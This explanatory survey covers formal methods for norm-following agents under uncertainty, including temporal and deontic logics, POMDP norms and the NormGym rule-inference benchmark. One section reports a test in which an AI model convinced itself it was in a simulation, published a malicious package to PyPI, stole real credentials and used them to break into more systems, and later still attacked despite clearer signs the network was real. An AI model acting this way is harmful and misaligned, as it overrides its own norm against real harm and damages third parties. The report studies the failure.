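Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, study norms for an agent that sees the state but can't be sure what its actions will do. They write the norms in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. In their example, a vacuum-cleaning robot shares two rooms with a person who wanders between them at random and makes messes. It has up to four norms, each with a weight:

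| Norm | In temporal logic (simplified) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | G (¬talk U ¬talking) | 5 |
| Avoid damage to yourself | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them come to harm | G ¬injured | 40,000 |

No policy can keep the rooms clean at every moment, because the person keeps making messes and the robot has to recharge. Every policy therefore has zero probability of satisfying all the norms, so maximizing that probability would not favor a careful policy. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot suspend a norm for one step, with a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The robot minimizes the expected total penalty, with a discount factor of 0.99.

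To plan, the program turns each norm into an automaton whose state records what the norm still requires. It then builds a larger MDP in which each state combines a state of the world with a state of every automaton. When the robot suspends a norm for a step, that norm's automaton stays in the same state.

Suppose the robot finds a puddle that will evaporate in three steps and would damage the robot if vacuumed. The penalty for leaving the puddle is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97, and the penalty for vacuuming it is 200, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room meanwhile, the robot goes there and cleans it up.

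If the hazard is broken glass instead of a puddle, it doesn't evaporate, and it injures the person whenever they walk into the room, which they do with probability 0.125 at each step. Leaving the glass for a single step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it costs 200 because it damages the robot, so this time the robot vacuums.

In the last scenario, the person is on the phone in the other room, and the robot can warn them to avoid the glass. The robot needs one step to reach them, and with probability 0.8 they are still speaking when it arrives. The average penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and the penalty for leaving the glass there forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

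That result depends on the discount factor. At 0.995, leaving the glass forever carries a penalty of 200 and the total rises to about 204, so the robot should vacuum after all. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether later violations should count for less.

The norm against injury isn't absolute either, because a probable violation counts as its probability times its weight, as in Huemer's proposal. If the robot couldn't warn the person, and the person had less than about a 1 in 40,000 chance of entering the room at each step, the expected penalty for leaving the glass forever would be less than 200. The robot would then protect itself and leave the glass where someone might eventually step on it.

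The planning problem also grows exponentially with the number of norms. At each step the agent can keep or suspend each norm, so 20 norms give more than a million combinations for every ordinary action.

### Obligations that include a probability

Temporal logic describes what an agent does but has no separate way to express what the agent ought to do. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, adds one. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses a version in which an agent ought to bring about a result if every action with the highest expected value guarantees that result.

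The result can itself be a probability. In their example, a drone carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital, and each move succeeds only 70% of the time. The designers want it to avoid a children's playground, but no policy may be able to guarantee that. They therefore write the obligation as

⊗[drone cstit: P≥0.75(never reach the playground)]

Here ⊗ means "ought" and "cstit" stands for "sees to it that". The formula amounts to a 25% risk limit with no end date and no discounting. Suppose the wind has a 10% chance of pushing the drone into the playground on each step beside it. A route with two such steps meets the requirement because it avoids the playground with probability 0.81, but a third step lowers that probability to 0.73, which is too low.

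Obligations defined over single actions can miss a good plan. Suppose the drone's best plan is to fly to a junction and then turn away from the playground. Flying to the junction doesn't by itself guarantee that the drone avoids the playground, because it could still turn the wrong way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore define strategic obligations, which are the results that every optimal policy guarantees if the agent follows it throughout. Their first program checks whether an MDP gives the agent such an obligation, and can handle tens of thousands of states. Their second program adjusts a policy until it delivers the required result, while keeping the expected reward as high as possible.

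This definition makes obligations depend on the reward function. If the most rewarding route passes too close to the playground, the drone has no obligation under this logic to keep away. The designer has to notice the missing obligation and impose it with the second program. The logic is therefore more useful for checking which obligations follow from a reward function than for deciding which obligations an agent should have.

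### Adding norms to a POMDP

Nickles and Rettinger (2009) made an early proposal for norms under hidden states in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Behavioral Norms*. Their deontic logic uses the symbol V to mark undesirable states. An action is forbidden if V holds after it, obligatory if omitting it is forbidden, and permitted if it isn't forbidden. To forbid a single action in a POMDP, the designer gives it a negative reward in every state and then runs an ordinary planner.

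Sequences of actions are harder to forbid than single actions. Suppose a norm forbids a robot to unlock a door and then drive away. If the designer only deletes the last step from a finished policy, the robot still unlocks the door and then stops beside it. Nickles and Rettinger prefer to lower the value of the beliefs the robot would reach by completing the sequence. If the planner does this while still searching for a policy, the lower value counts against starting the sequence.

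They also use logic to correct the robot's beliefs. If the knowledge base rules out a state, the program sets that state's probability to zero and rescales the others. For example, suppose nobody can be behind the corner while the fire door is locked. A robot that knows the door is locked can then remove "occupied" from its belief support, which it could never do using its unreliable camera alone. But if the rule about the door is wrong, the robot ignores a real hazard, as a shield does when its model omits a possible transition.

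The proposal is an extended abstract without experiments. Its penalties make violations less likely but don't rule them out. Its logic also has no operator for belief, so it can't express a norm such as "do not drive on unless you know that the corner is empty".

### Obeying by belief and by fact

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, add that operator. They consider a self-driving car that should move to the right to let an emergency vehicle pass, although a cyclist may be there. One norm could forbid the move if the car believes a cyclist is present, and a stricter norm could forbid it if the car can't rule a cyclist out. A car with no opinion about the cyclist may move under the first norm but not under the second. For a POMDP agent, "believes" can mean that something is true in every state of the belief support, and "can't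 rule out" can mean that it is true in at least one.

In their framework, the agent makes a single decision and tries to minimize the total weight of the norms it breaks. The objectively best decision minimizes this weight given the facts, while the subjectively best decision minimizes it in the worst situation compatible with the agent's beliefs. Suppose the duty to make way has weight 1, and the ban on moving right when a cyclist is there has weight 2. A car that is unsure whether a cyclist is there stays where it is, because staying breaks a norm of weight 1 and moving could break one of weight 2. If there is no cyclist, this is objectively the wrong decision.

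The blind corner gives a similar case with probabilities. Let the delivery robot carry something urgent, so that waiting breaks a norm of weight 1, and let driving into an occupied corner break a norm of weight 50. The camera has reported "clear" once, so the probability that someone is there is 0.012. The costs are:

| Decision | If the corner is empty | If it is occupied | Worst case | Average over the belief |
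|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.61 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Objectively, the robot ought to drive on if the corner is empty and wait if it is occupied. When the camera reports a corner as clear, a robot that prepares for the worst case always waits, which is objectively wrong at 81 of every 82 such corners. A robot that minimizes average loss always drives on, which is objectively wrong at the remaining corner because it hits someone there.

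Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averages because the situations compatible with an agent's beliefs need not be equally likely. That is a good reason when the agent has no probabilities, but in a POMDP it has them. The worst-case rule also has the main weakness of an absolute rule, because the robot still would not be allowed to drive after 50 more "clear" readings.

Engesser and Ciabattoni then prove that the objective and subjective verdicts coincide under two conditions:

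- The norms are local. Their conditions refer only to the agent's own beliefs, and the agent either controls what each norm requires or has a definite belief about it. The agent must also have a definite belief about whether the norm itself is in force, unless it decides that too.
- The agent's beliefs are truthful. It may lack an opinion about some facts, but every belief it does have about the fixed facts is correct.

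The designer can make the car's norms local by rewriting them as follows. The car must move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it can't rule out a cyclist. A car that is unsure whether there is a cyclist and stays put breaks neither norm, either according to its own beliefs or in fact.

But if there is no cyclist, the emergency vehicle is still stuck behind a car that had room to move. The rewritten norms make the two verdicts agree by requiring less of the car, whose behaviour hasn't changed. They do have practical advantages, since the car can always tell whether it is complying, and a program can convert its decision into weighted MaxSAT, a standard problem of satisfying logical conditions so that the violated ones have the lowest possible total weight. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet tested this conversion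 on realistic problems.

Truthfulness is a demanding condition for a robot with an unreliable camera. If the robot believes the corner is empty after one "clear" reading, it is wrong one time in 82. If it believes only what is true in every state to which it assigns nonzero probability, its beliefs are true as long as its model is correct, but it never believes that the corner is empty.

### A real network mistaken for a simulation

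A false belief contributed to a real violation in cybersecurity tests of Claude, a family of AI models developed by Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes the company's explanation that testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

According to The Decoder, the model Claude Mythos 5 reasoned correctly that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026 and it didn't recognize the certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites. It uploaded the package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The hidden code stole a security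 company's credentials, which the model used to get into more of the company's systems.

The norm "do not publish this if the network is real" fails if the agent wrongly believes that the network is simulated. A stricter norm, "do not publish this unless you can rule out that the network is real", would have applied as long as the model had any doubt, but would not have helped once the model had convinced itself that the network was simulated.

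The false belief is only part of the explanation, however. In a follow-up test, Anthropic changed the transcript to include clearer signs that the network was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it now considered real harm more likely. Even the stricter norm applied in this case, and the model broke it. Better beliefs prevent violations only if the agent also gives the norm enough weight.

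### A duty to find out first

Subjective obligations depend on beliefs, so new information can change what an agent ought to do. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) presents a logic in which an agent ought to take the action with the highest expected value, given what it and others will know afterwards.

One of his examples is the miners' puzzle, which resembles Jackson's. A flood threatens ten miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten and blocking the wrong one saves nobody, so blocking either saves five on average. Blocking neither saves nine for certain, so the rescuers ought to block neither. If they could first find out where the miners are, they could save all ten, which is one more than by blocking neither. They therefore ought to look first only if the delay would lose fewer than one life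 on average.

The example of Jackson's doctor shows that some information creates no such duty. A perfect test to identify the cure would raise the expected value of her best choice from 90 to 100. But if the test is right only 90% of the time, the drug it indicates has an expected value of 80, so she ought to give drug A whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing to her. If it is right 99% of the time, the indicated drug has an expected value of 98, so the test raises the expected value of her best choice by 8. Free information is never a disadvantage under this standard, but it can be under a risk limit that applies again after every reading.

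Cignarale's second example is about informing someone else. Alice has to choose between two drugs for a patient. The first nearly always works, but it is useless if the patient has a certain allergy. The second works for 40% of patients, regardless of allergy. Alice doesn't know whether the patient is allergic, and the logic treats both possibilities as equally likely, so the first drug has an expected value of 50 and the second has 40. Alice ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Bethany tells her, Alice ought to give the second drug, so Bethany ought to tell her.

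The assumption of equal probabilities affects Alice's choice. If she could use the true frequency of the allergy, she would choose the second drug without help whenever more than 60% of such patients had it. Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities for future work.

The examples are also more reliable than the proof system. Under one axiom, if an agent has no obligation to take a possible action on condition φ, it must have an obligation to take it on condition not-φ. But by the paper's own definition, the agent has neither obligation when another action has a higher expected value.

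### When the norm itself is hidden

The agents discussed so far know the norms but are unsure about the world. A newcomer to a care home or an office may see everything that happens and still not know the local rules. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic also allows an agent to be subject to a prohibition without believing that it is.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can work out such rules. A newcomer has to reach two goals in a simulated place, such as a café, that it shares with five to nine other agents. The newcomer sees the whole layout and everyone's actions. The only hidden part of the state is the norm, which stays the same throughout. Agents can physically violate the norm, but when one does, everyone sees a red X on it for one step.

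Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary norms so that models could not rely on customs they had already learned. Twelve restrict where an agent may go, and 11 regulate how or when it may move. Another 16 set the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag. The last 11 govern shared resources, for instance by reserving certain seats for agents wearing a particular shirt colour.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. After each step, it writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. It then keeps its final answer and goes through new episodes, some in the same layout and some in a different one. The shortest route to the goals always breaks the norm, so ignoring the norm can't lead to success by luck. The table gives the share of episodes in which the newcomer reached both goals without a violation:

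| Newcomer | Same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| DQN, trained separately on each norm | 8.0–12.7% | 2.0% |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm in advance | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm when given it, so most of its failures without that help came from not working out the norm. The human figure overstates typical human performance because it counts only the best performance on each of 25 norms.

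Models learned mainly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from others' correct behavior. Most people, by contrast, reported relying at least partly on watching others. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to stay more than six cells away from members of other groups. Over the 56 steps it held this belief, other agents made 173 moves that would have broken such a rule, and none received a red X. Every violation brings a red X, so any one of those moves was enough to refute the belief, but the model changed it only after being penalized itself.

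Learning this way defeats the purpose of a safety rule, because the agent has to break the norm to discover it. Watching others is the safe alternative, much like taking a camera reading before driving. But if a new agent had to avoid every possible violation from its first step, it might have no permitted action. Even standing still could break a norm that requires agents to move and wait in a set pattern.

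Li and colleagues also tried to train the skill. They fine-tuned a small model on some of the norms and tested it on other norms from the same family. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions raised its success rate from 0 to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents during the test.

Norms are harder to infer in real communities, because people often let violations pass. If people object to only half of all violations, each unpunished move halves the odds that a norm forbids it, and ten reduce the odds by a factor of about 1,000. The probability that the norm exists never reaches zero, so an agent under an absolute rule against possible violations could never make that move, however often it saw others do so without complaint.
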